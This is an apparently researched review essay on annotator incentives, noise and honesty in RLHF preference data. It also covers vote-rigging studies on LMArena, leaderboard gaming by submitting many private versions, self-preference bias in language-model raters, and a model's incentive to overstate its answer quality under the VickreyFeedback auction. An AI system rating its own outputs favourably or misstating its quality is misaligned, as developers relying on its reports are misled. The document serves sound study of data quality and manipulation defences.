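Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs, including 100 gold questions. Reading all 1,000 would take time worth $500 to her. She answers gold questions correctly whenever she reads them, and half the time when she clicks at random. The developer offers a $600 bonus for at least 90 correct gold answers. She has practically no chance of the bonus if she clicks at random throughout, but if she reads every pair, she is sure to get it and comes out $100 ahead.

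But she can do better by reading nine tenths of the pairs and clicking at random on the rest. She still gets the bonus about 99% of the time, and she expects to come out about $143 ahead. If the developer adds more gold questions and keeps the pass mark at 90%, luck matters less and she can skip even more pairs. With very many gold questions, she needs to read only slightly more than 80% of the pairs.

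More testing therefore helps less than statistics textbooks suggest. For an annotator whose effort is fixed, the chance of failing her by mistake shrinks exponentially as the test gets longer, but a strategic annotator uses the extra reliability to work less. The papers measure the resulting loss as the gap between how well the developer does and how well it would do if it could observe effort directly. With n test items, this gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 items to 400 still leaves 44% of the gap.

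*How Humans Help LLMs* shows that paying in proportion to the score works better, because the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the same increase leaves only 25% of it. In the example, the developer could pay the annotator $12 for each percentage point she scores above 50 on the gold questions. Skipping ten pairs saves her $5 but lowers her expected score by half a point, which costs her $6, so she reads every pair.

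The gap exists because annotators dislike risk and want extra pay for bearing it. If they cared only about average pay, and the developer could set payments freely, a proportional contract would eliminate the gap, no matter how few items the developer tested.

### What makes a good test question

The golden-questions paper recommends test items that have a clear answer and look like the other items. The researchers find them by picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's preference matched the recorded human choice on more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

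They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, to judge which of two responses was safer. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were gold. The gold questions looked like all the others for half the participants, while the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular response. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right.

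| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both | Accuracy, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from worse ones somewhat more sharply, but with only 45 people in each half, the difference between 11 and 7 points could be due to chance. Even the people who failed did far better than random clicking, so a developer who discarded all their labels would lose a lot of good data. The experiment shows how well gold questions identify careful annotators, but not whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

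### Checking an annotator against herself

Many pairs have no clear answer, so a developer can't use them as gold questions. The developer can ask an expert to label them too, but honest people often disagree about such pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* therefore proposes showing an annotator some pairs twice and paying her for giving the same answer both times.

If she reads a share η of the pairs and clicks at random on the rest, the two checks give these chances of agreement:

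agreement with an expert = 1/2 + 2η × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

agreement with herself = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ)/2

Here p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, q is the chance that the expert does, and δ allows for honest changes of mind. The table compares an annotator who reads everything with one who reads nothing, assuming p = q and δ = 0.02. The last column gives roughly how many pairs the developer must check to tell the two apart with at most a 5% chance of misjudging either.

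| Check | Careful annotator agrees | Random clicker agrees | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, opinion split 60–40 | 52% | 50% | 6,800 |
| Expert, opinion split 80–20 | 68% | 50% | 80 |
| Expert, opinion split 95–5 | 90.5% | 50% | 13 |
| Her own earlier answer | 99% | 50% | 5 |

Catching an annotator who skips only some of the pairs takes more checks. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of four real datasets, even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 labels from each annotator. They point out that a company that can pay experts for this much checking could hire them to do the labelling instead.

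However, annotators can pass a repeated-pair check by following any consistent rule. One who always picks the longer answer, without reading either, will agree with herself every time, and so will one who always picks the answer that suits her politics.

### Filtering users by which model they prefer

Chatbot users also supply labels when a developer shows them two replies and asks which is better. The developer doesn't choose their questions and can't make them answer twice, so neither gold questions nor repeated pairs will work. *Users as Annotators* suggests taking the two replies from different models, one of which is known to be better. The model behind the method is

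chance of picking the better model's reply = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness and μ is how often fully attentive users prefer the better model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the better model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a random clicker picks it in 25. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then how attentive each user probably is, and the developer drops the labels of those who seem least attentive.

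In one set of tests, the researchers simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, trained a model on their labels, and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained model. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the win rate from 58% to 64% when μ was 0.98, and from 60% to 64% when it was 0.74. When both replies came from the same model, filtering had no information to use, and the rate stayed at 59%.

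A reward model simulated the attentive users, so they all had the same taste, unlike real users. The method assumes that attentive users prefer the better model at the same average rate. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's short answers half the time would look the same as someone clicking at random, and the filter would remove her. Where this assumption is false, the paper suggests grouping similar users or taking account of what they ask.

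These checks do little against steering. Gold questions have answers that almost nobody disputes, but an annotator who wants to steer the results can lie mostly on close calls. In the bonus example, she could read all 1,000 pairs, answer every gold question correctly, lie about 50 close calls on tone and still collect her $600. A chatbot user who votes honestly on everything except one political topic would also look attentive.

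### How much one person's labels weigh

The case for quality control relies on each annotator having very little influence, which depends on how many people share the work. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had split the work equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the labels. If five of them had done half of it, those five would have supplied an average of 10% each. InstructGPT dates from 2022, and teams may be much larger now. To judge the risk for a current model, one would need its developer to disclose how many people labelled for it and what share of the labels came from the busiest.

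An annotator who supplies a small share of all labels can still supply a large share of those on one topic. Someone who supplies 1% of all labels might supply half of those on vaccines if she is one of the few people on the team with medical training. Her influence on the model's answers about vaccines would then depend mainly on her share of the vaccine labels and on how far the reward model generalises from other topics.

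### Voters on public leaderboards

Steering is more plausible when people can choose to become annotators. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. The site gets more than a million visitors a month, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*.

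Some of those visitors may have money at stake. AI companies advertise their positions on the leaderboard, and gamblers bet on which company has the best model. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put trading in AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025 and described LMArena as one of traders' main sources of information. One trader said he had made $170,000 since the start of the year. The article doesn't accuse anyone of voting to win a bet, but a trader like him could gain far more from a few hundred votes than a hired annotator could from a few hundred labels.

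Several groups have studied how far such votes could move the ranking:

- Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes are bad, a model can move by up to five places. The bad votes can come from people who don't care or from people who are cheating.
- Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones covering 129 models. A few hundred strategic votes could improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, a model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by only one.
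- *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that 126 votes for one low-ranked model would raise it by one place, and 1,246 would raise it by fifty.
- *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) builds on the known weaknesses of Borda count and finds that strategic voting works on LMArena data too, as do two other kinds of manipulation.

The low-ranked model had only 2,443 votes to begin with, so 1,246 more was a large addition. The 126 votes count only comparisons in which that model appeared. Any one model appears in about 1% of comparisons, so a voter would have to go through more than 10,000 of them, and Min and colleagues note that daily voting limits could prevent this. Their own strategy needs fewer votes because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. But it requires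 the voter to recognise models whose names the site hides.

These findings show what could happen. Min and colleagues warned the site in September 2024 and ran their experiments on a copy of its data to avoid contaminating the real ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* leaves tests on live rankings to future work. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the site's defences, which include detecting malicious users, blocking bots and limiting votes from each internet address. It does not investigate dishonest voting, but it warns that telling companies the aliases of their own models may make such voting easier.

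They did report that large companies could influence the ranking in a different way, by testing many private versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best result. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Meta tested at least 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Submitting ten nearly identical versions could add around 100 points to a model's score, enough to make it look as if it would beat an equally good rival 64% of the time. LMArena disputes the study, but Meta acknowledged entering a chatbot it had optimised for the benchmark, and the unoptimised model later did much worse.

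None of this required anyone to cast a dishonest vote, but it shows that companies with a large stake in people's judgements will try to influence the outcome when doing so is easy. Choosing the best of 27 versions is easier and less risky than organising thousands of false votes. If LMArena stopped companies from choosing among versions in this way, buying votes might become more attractive.

The Decoder reports that companies receive users' questions and preferences from the site, and that training on more of this data improves a model's position in the ranking. A visitor who votes dishonestly may therefore mislabel companies' training data as well as distort the ranking.

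### What is known about hired annotators and ordinary users

There is less evidence about hired annotators. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so an annotator's politics could easily affect her labels. But an annotator who marks down an answer because she finds it harmful is doing what Anthropic asked, so a political pattern in the labels would not be evidence of lying.

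None of the studies discussed here caught a hired annotator or a chatbot user misreporting in order to change a model. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because none of the studies was set up to detect it. The Prolific experiment asked about safety on pairs with fairly clear answers and didn't tell participants that their choices would train anything. *Users as Annotators* used simulated users, and the simulation included inattention but no motive to steer the model.

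On present evidence, a developer with a large hired workforce should deal with carelessness first, because its cause is obvious, there is some direct evidence of it, and the remedies are cheap. The same evidence is much less reassuring about steering when the team is small, the topic is politically sensitive, or the labels come from anonymous volunteers.

### Language models as raters

Language model annotators don't get bored, and on some tasks they are better than people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a large collection of preference data, compared labels from people alone with labels from people and language models together. The combination scored higher on two measures (87% against 81%, and 77% against 76%) and helped most on objective tasks, where models with tools could check the answer. The paper also found that different language models had strong biases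 of their own.

A bias matters more in a model than in a person because one model can do all the labelling. GPT-4 rated all the answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four answers to each. A bias in GPT-4 therefore affects the whole dataset, whereas a bias in one of a thousand annotators has little effect, and collecting more ratings from GPT-4 doesn't reduce it.

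One bias to test for is self-preference, where a model rates its own answers above equally good answers from other models. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's in half of all pairs, but model A picks its own in 60% without being told which model wrote which. The extra ten percentage points might be self-preference. But if an unrelated model C also picks A's answers 60% of the time, the gap more likely comes from something language models in general overrate, such as length.

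Payment can't correct such a bias, because a language model has nothing to spend money on and the fee goes to the company that runs it. *VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) nevertheless proposes an auction in which four language models each submit an answer and state its quality. The buyer takes the two answers with the highest stated quality and pays both models according to the lower of the two figures. Zhang and Duan argue that this makes stating the quality truthfully each model's best strategy.

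The payment rule wouldn't make a model state its quality truthfully, even if the model wanted money. If the stated qualities are 9, 7, 5 and 4, the first two models each earn 7. The second could claim 8.9 and earn 8.9, because its own claim sets the payment. The experiments don't reveal this problem because they use GPT-4's existing ratings as the stated qualities and treat them as truthful, so no model had to decide what to claim.

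A developer can retrain the rater, as Qiu and colleagues did when they used peer-prediction scores as a training reward. It can also replace the rater, combine several raters with different biases, or show each pair in both orders to see whether the verdict changes. These forms of quality control work only if the developer has some way to recognise a good rating.

### An experiment that would settle it

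The dispute about human annotators is over whether knowing what their labels are for changes what they report. A developer could test this by having the same annotators label similar pairs with and without that knowledge.

The developer would first ask each annotator for her views on some contested topics, well before the labelling, so that the questions seemed to serve another purpose. She would then label two batches of pairs. For one batch, the developer would tell her nothing about how it would use her labels. For the other, it would say truthfully that they will train a chatbot with millions of users. It would randomly choose which batch came first and which pairs went into each. Both batches would pay the same and mix contested topics with neutral ones. For each pair, the developer would ask "Which answer will most users prefer?", so that it could compare her reports with what users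 later chose.

If annotators are only careless, the announcement should make no difference, or make them slightly more accurate on every topic because the work now seems to matter. If they steer, their reports should move towards their own views and away from what users choose, mainly on the contested topics. To detect a shift from 60% to 65% in how often annotators pick the answer that matches their views, the developer would need roughly 1,500 contested pairs in each condition, and more if each person's labels are correlated. InstructGPT's 40 contractors could have labelled that many by judging about 75 contested pairs each.

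## Whether there is a true preference to report

An annotator can misreport her preference only if she has one. In the examples so far, she knew which reply she preferred and only had to decide whether to say so. Real annotators often give a different answer when they see the same pair again, and some may have no view until a developer asks for one.

### When an honest answer is random

The Bradley-Terry model allows an honest annotator to contradict herself. If her real reward for the polite reply is higher by 1 than for the other reply, she picks the polite one 73% of the time. If she sees the pair twice and doesn't remember her first answer, she contradicts herself about 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Even with a reward gap of 3, she does so 9% of the time. A single click therefore can't be true or false the way a stated belief can.

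This is why Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty by how likely an annotator is to choose each reply. They argue that letting annotators flip individual labels instead would blur the line between manipulation and correcting noise. Suppose an annotator usually prefers the polite reply, but today the blunt one strikes her as better. If she picks the polite one anyway because she knows her usual taste, it's hard to call that a lie. But if she does this every time, the effect is the same as exaggerating her preference.

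Careful reading causes a similar problem. Her odds depend on the reward gap relative to the size of her random error, so if she halves the error by reading more carefully, she picks the polite reply 88% of the time. A less careful annotator who exaggerates her gap from 1 to 2 picks it just as often. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) acknowledges this ambiguity in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators also state how strongly they prefer an answer. Stronger preferences could reflect larger reward gaps or less noise, and the data can't distinguish the two. So a payment that makes people read carefully also changes which odds count as honest.

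The developer could instead ask the annotator for the probability that she would choose one response over the other. A single report of 73% gives as much information as about 300 independent clicks, which would estimate the figure to within five points. But a scoring rule can't reward an honest forecast of her own clicks, because she controls them. She also may not know the probability herself.

Retests show how often people change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

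An annotator who picks her favourite 80% of the time would match her earlier answer 68% of the time. So would a group that has firm preferences on 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't separate the two explanations, because 52% of pairs would get three identical answers under either one. With four rounds, the share of pairs with identical answers would be 41% under the first explanation and 44% under the second, so a developer would need a lot of data to tell noisy reports of a real preference from no preference.

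### Answers formed on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave answers that looked random. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Psychologists, notably Paul Slovic, later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that both problems affect the data used for RLHF, especially on questions about values.

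Ghafouri and colleagues studied two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people talked to language models and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, this happened in 36% of the similar pairs. For PRISM, their main table gives 20%, but a robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 55%, so it's unclear how common the problem is there.

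They then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given different scores to the same exchange. One participant scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on how the reader looked at it.

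These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for their differing scores. PRISM's participants also scored each opening reply alongside up to three others, so a greeting may have received a different score because the other replies were better or worse.

PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that were considered equivalent in meaning, which makes it possible to test whether wording affects ratings. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator rated two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

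To see whether inconsistency affects the combined result, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of as many of her ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator rates prompts on one theme no more alike than prompts in general. When the annotators are split at the median ratio, the more consistent half rates prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The abstract gives the shift from removing inconsistent annotators as over 13 points, which is the gap between the two halves.

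They also repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting ratings above 50 as votes for "harmful". Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The abstract's figure of 18.6% for filtering's effect appears to be the sum of these two counts, as a share of the 150 prompts.

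The ratio is also a doubtful measure of unstable preferences. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm, so an annotator who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one will give varied ratings within the theme. The filter may therefore remove some of the most discerning annotators. Many of the prompts are borderline, so keeping only a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

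People can also defend a choice they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They didn't report 91% of the swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected answer had. This shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a settled view, but it doesn't prove that they had no preference. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some may have noticed the swap but kept quiet.

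### Beliefs about what the system can do

An annotator whose values stay the same can still change her labels when she learns something about the system. Suppose she compares two videos of a self-driving car, one taking a fast route along a cliff and the other a slow route inland. She prefers the cliff road if she thinks the car drives perfectly and the inland road if she thinks it sometimes swerves, and her answer is honest in either case.

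Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with simulated driving. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small: if we pick one person at random from each of these groups, the one who saw the crash has about a 65% chance of being more cautious, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video didn't differ reliably from either of the others.

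Dandekar and colleagues also simulated how such beliefs affect training. An agent had to cross a grid with cliffs, and in one version it moved at random half the time. Training on labels from a simulated annotator who knew this gave an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 when the annotator thought the agent never moved at random. When the agent in fact never did, labels from an annotator who expected it to do so half the time lowered the score from 7.92 to 3.47. To correct such errors, a developer has to tell annotators what the system can do. Paying them for honesty won't help, since they are already honest.

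### Differences of taste

When two annotators disagree, they may have different tastes, or they may share a taste and report it with error. Asking each annotator the same question twice can help separate these explanations. If everyone has the same favourite and picks it 80% of the time, an annotator agrees with a peer 68% of the time, and with her own earlier answer just as often. If a quarter of people have the opposite favourite, she still agrees with herself 68% of the time, but two randomly chosen people agree only about 55% of the time.

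*TASTE* (2026), which covers designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, uses voting cycles instead. Majority votes produce fewer cycles than random rankings would if everyone shares one weak order of preference and reports it with error, and more if there are several factions with unrelated tastes. But two camps with fixed rankings produce no cycles, because the larger camp wins every vote.

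How much annotators disagree varies greatly with the material. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers' agreement about which of two stories was better was barely above chance. Their written reasons suggest that their tastes differed, since some put clarity first and others emotional immediacy. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five experts on visual aesthetics agreed much more, and their agreement was higher when they compared images than when they rated them one at a time. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that human judges agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% of the time on prompts tailored to a particular user. The 40% figure is weak evidence because its margin of error is 43 points.

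A developer can't learn much about an annotator's taste from her background. In PluriHarms, annotators' measured traits, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. Still, fitting safety models to each person's ratings improved the models' predictions, so people differ in ways that these traits don't explain.

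Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, also found stable differences between people in PRISM, especially in how much they cared about length. But personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared taste improved them by 1.11 points. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate one person's tastes well. This is a practical obstacle for any training rule that estimates each annotator's weights separately before taking the median.

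Peer payments depend on how often people agree. Suppose two replies are equally popular, an annotator earns a fixed prize for matching a peer, and reading the replies takes 50 cents' worth of their time. The table shows how large the prize must be for honest reading to pay better on average than random clicking. The first row uses an approximate percentage converted from the experts' agreement statistic, and the second uses how often Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels.

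| What people judged | Two people agree | Gain from honesty per $1 of prize | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, by experts | 69% | 19 cents | $2.70 |
| Chatbot answers | 56% | 6 cents | $8.20 |
| Stories | 52% | 2 cents | $26 |

We would also see 52% agreement if 60% of readers always liked one style and 40% always liked the other. A reader who knows she is in the smaller group would then do better to report the larger group's preference, however large the prize for matching a peer. Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction for common answers doesn't give her a reason to be honest if she already knows the 60–40 split. She learns nothing new about a peer from her own taste, so she expects to earn zero whatever she says.

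A developer can avoid this problem by asking annotators what share of users will prefer each answer. That share can be fixed for a given wording and group of users, even if many individuals would change their minds tomorrow. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language model raters to predict the whole distribution of human judgements. But with this approach the developer doesn't learn what the annotator herself wants.

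### Whether payment can buy a settled view

Someone who favours incentives can reply that flat pay gives people little reason to think. If a developer paid them enough to read properly and reflect, they might form lasting views. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded people's reading as they compared answers, provides some indirect support for this. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with one another. But going back and forth between the two answers at least twice was more common among those who disagreed, so extra attention can also be a sign of indecision. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer paid people to read more.

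Reflection is most likely to help when an annotator has conflicting considerations to weigh, as with the answer about Kanye West. It would probably add little to a judgement of "Hi there! How can I help you today?" If she forms her view only because a payment made her reflect, the payment has helped create the preference it was supposed to reveal. A developer might reasonably want that considered view more than her first reaction, but would have to tell her so when asking the question.

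A retest under different kinds of pay would show whether the reply is right. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't show this because everyone earned a flat hourly rate. A developer could randomly give half its annotators flat pay and offer the other half a bonus for careful work on gold questions mixed in with the real pairs. Two weeks later, both groups would judge the real pairs again for flat pay, with some pairs worded as before and others rephrased. The developer shouldn't pay annotators for repeating their earlier answers, since they could earn the money by using any shortcut consistently.

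If the bonus helps people form stable views, those who received it should repeat their choices more often, including on the rephrased pairs. If they improve only where the wording is identical, they may be remembering their earlier answers. If they improve on both but pick the longer reply more often than the other group, they may be using length as a shortcut. If they don't improve on bland exchanges, the developer should probably stop asking about those. Detecting a rise in self-agreement from 68% to 75% would take about 650 repeated pairs in each group, and more if each person's answers are correlated.

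Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend letting annotators answer "unsure" without a penalty. This conflicts with paying for matches. If a match pays $1, a guess is worth 50 cents on average, so an annotator with no preference will guess unless "unsure" pays at least that much. But if it does, someone who hasn't read the replies can collect the same money by answering "unsure" every time.

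## Whether people respond to these payments as theory predicts

A payment that makes honesty the best-paid choice helps a developer only if annotators then report honestly. To test whether people do, a researcher must know what an honest report would be, but there is no way to look up someone's private taste. Economists therefore often tell participants the right answer, such as the odds of a random draw, and then pay them for reporting it.

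### Explaining the binarised rule

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarised rule, under which a more accurate report gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize, here $8. Students at the University of Pittsburgh played ten rounds. In each round, they learned the chance that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then reported how likely red was. To answer honestly, they only had to repeat that number.

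The table shows what a student could earn when the chance of red was 80%.

| Report | Chance of the prize if red | Chance of the prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The researchers told every student that her most accurate guess would give her the best chance of winning. They then varied how much else the students knew, with about 60 students in each version.

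| What the students knew | False reports | False reports when the right answer wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a short description of the prize draw | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the two chances for each report they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Also a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Seeing the actual payments made students much less honest. In the third version, 85% of them misreported at least once. False reports were off by 17 percentage points on average, so most weren't accidental, and they tended to shift towards 50%. Reports from students who knew only that accuracy paid more did not tend to shift that way.

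Another group started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Experience with the payments led them to misreport more often, and their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Some students did so deliberately. One explained that reporting 50% secured a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. This works like insurance. A student who believes 80% but reports 70% lowers her overall chance of the prize by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. The researchers paid for only two of each student's thirty guesses, so this lie cost her about half a cent on average.

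The binarised rule is meant to work however much people dislike risk, and students' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. The calculator helped, which suggests that some students had combined the two chances incorrectly. For rounds where the right answer wasn't 50%, Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports to this mistake and 37% to something else about the payments. The other 38% would have happened without the numbers.

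To test the payments on their own, the researchers had 162 other participants choose among the same pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs or accuracy. When the chance of red was 20%, half picked a more balanced pair than the one with the best overall odds, and a fifth picked a more lopsided one. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, the three researchers separate tests of the bare incentives from tests of how people behave inside a mechanism, and the binarised rule failed both kinds. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%, but a reanalysis can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

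Students in the same experiment also did a task that, like judging two replies to an email, takes more thought than repeating a number. They had to revise their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. When the correct estimate was not close to 50% or certainty, students who saw the payments answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who didn't.

The problem also appeared with beliefs that participants had formed themselves. Danz and colleagues had 142 students from another university add up numbers and then estimate their chance of having ranked first in a group of four. Among those who didn't see how the rule paid, men rated their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who did see it, the gap was only 4 points and was not statistically significant. Two other studies, which paid students for guessing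 their rank correctly, had also found men more confident. Showing people the payments therefore probably hid a real difference in confidence between men and women.

The same distortion would make preferences look weaker than they are. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved about 29% of the way towards 50% when the right answer was 20% or 80%. If annotators who believed that 80% of users preferred the polite reply shifted their reports by the same proportion, their average report would be about 71%. The developer would then fit a reward gap of 0.91 between the two replies instead of 1.39.

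### Where the binarised rule did better

Hossain and Okui found more favourable results for their binarised rule. They recruited 153 students at Hokkaido University and showed each the colours of 100 balls in an urn. After ten unpaid practice rounds in which they saw what each rule would have paid, the students stated the chance of drawing a particular colour, once under the binarised rule and once under the quadratic rule, which paid money directly.

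The average squared error was 106 under the binarised rule and 170 under the quadratic one (p = 0.044), so the typical error was about 10 points instead of 13. The paper describes the improvement as 8 points, but that is the square root of the difference between the average squared errors, which overstates how much closer the reports were.

The binarised rule didn't make reports fully accurate either. According to the paper's fitted lines, students facing a true chance of 20% reported about 21% on average under the binarised rule and 25% under the quadratic one. When the true chance was 80%, they reported about 76% under both. Average reports under the binarised rule differed significantly from the true chances (p = 0.012).

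In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts. For this task, theory predicts that even cautious people will give an honest estimate under either rule, and the researchers found no meaningful difference between the two. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh report in *Replication* that the first experiment's findings hold in a near replication.

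These results are compatible with those from Pittsburgh because Hossain and Okui tested whether their rule works better than an older one, while Danz and colleagues tested whether people report more honestly when they know how a rule pays. In an online experiment with 60 students in each version, showing the payments under the quadratic rule also raised false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2% when the right answer wasn't 50%. A developer choosing between the two rules has some reason to prefer the binarised one, but neither experiment shows that explaining the formula would produce honest reports.

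Older evidence also counts against lottery payments. Hossain and Okui contrast their results with a 1999 experiment by Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink, in which people's choices were closer to those of someone indifferent to risk when they were paid in money than when they were paid in lottery tickets.

### Simpler questions and larger penalties

Developers could also ask annotators for their preferences without tying pay to the answers. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed ways of eliciting beliefs and found that complex payment rules with good theoretical properties don't systematically do better than unpaid questions. People answering unpaid questions may give an easy default such as 50% or say what makes them look good, but Charness and colleagues conclude that complicated payments introduce biases that appear to be just as serious.

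Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon found similar evidence in an online experiment that compared the binarised rule and another complex method with unpaid questions. According to their research centre's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the theoretical advantages of the complex methods did not always lead to better data.

Charness and colleagues suspect that simple paid questions would beat both, though they found very few studies that made the comparison. They recommend, for example, asking how many out of ten people will do something and paying a fixed prize for an exactly correct answer. In the email example, the developer would ask, "How many of the next ten users will choose the polite reply?"

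An annotator can see why she should give her best guess without understanding a formula. The penalty for reporting a different guess is also much larger. Suppose she believes each user independently has an 80% chance of choosing the polite reply.

| Her answer | Chance of the prize, ten-user question | Chance of the prize, binarised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 | 30% | 84% |
| 7 in 10 | 20% | 83% |
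| 5 in 10 | 3% | 75% |

An annotator who says 7 instead of 8 loses a third of her expected winnings under the simple question and about 1% under the binarised rule. But under the simple question she will usually lose even when she is honest, and the developer needs ten users' choices for each item instead of one. Paying for any answer within one of the correct number would raise her chances of winning but make the best answer less exact.

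Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision. If the developer only needs to know which reply most users will prefer, it can ask that and pay for a correct answer. This reveals less about the annotator's confidence, but an honest rough answer may be more useful than a distorted number.

### Payments for agreement

Peer payments add a difficulty, because an annotator's best report depends on what she expects others to report. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested one such payment in an online game. Players repeatedly received private information and reported it, and their pay depended on one another's reports. Honest reporting was an equilibrium, but there were also equilibria in which everyone ignored the information.

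The players often settled on the uninformative patterns, even in versions of the game where some of these patterns paid less than honesty or were no longer equilibria. Most players were consistently honest when they received flat pay that didn't depend on other players' reports, so the payment scheme itself created the problem.

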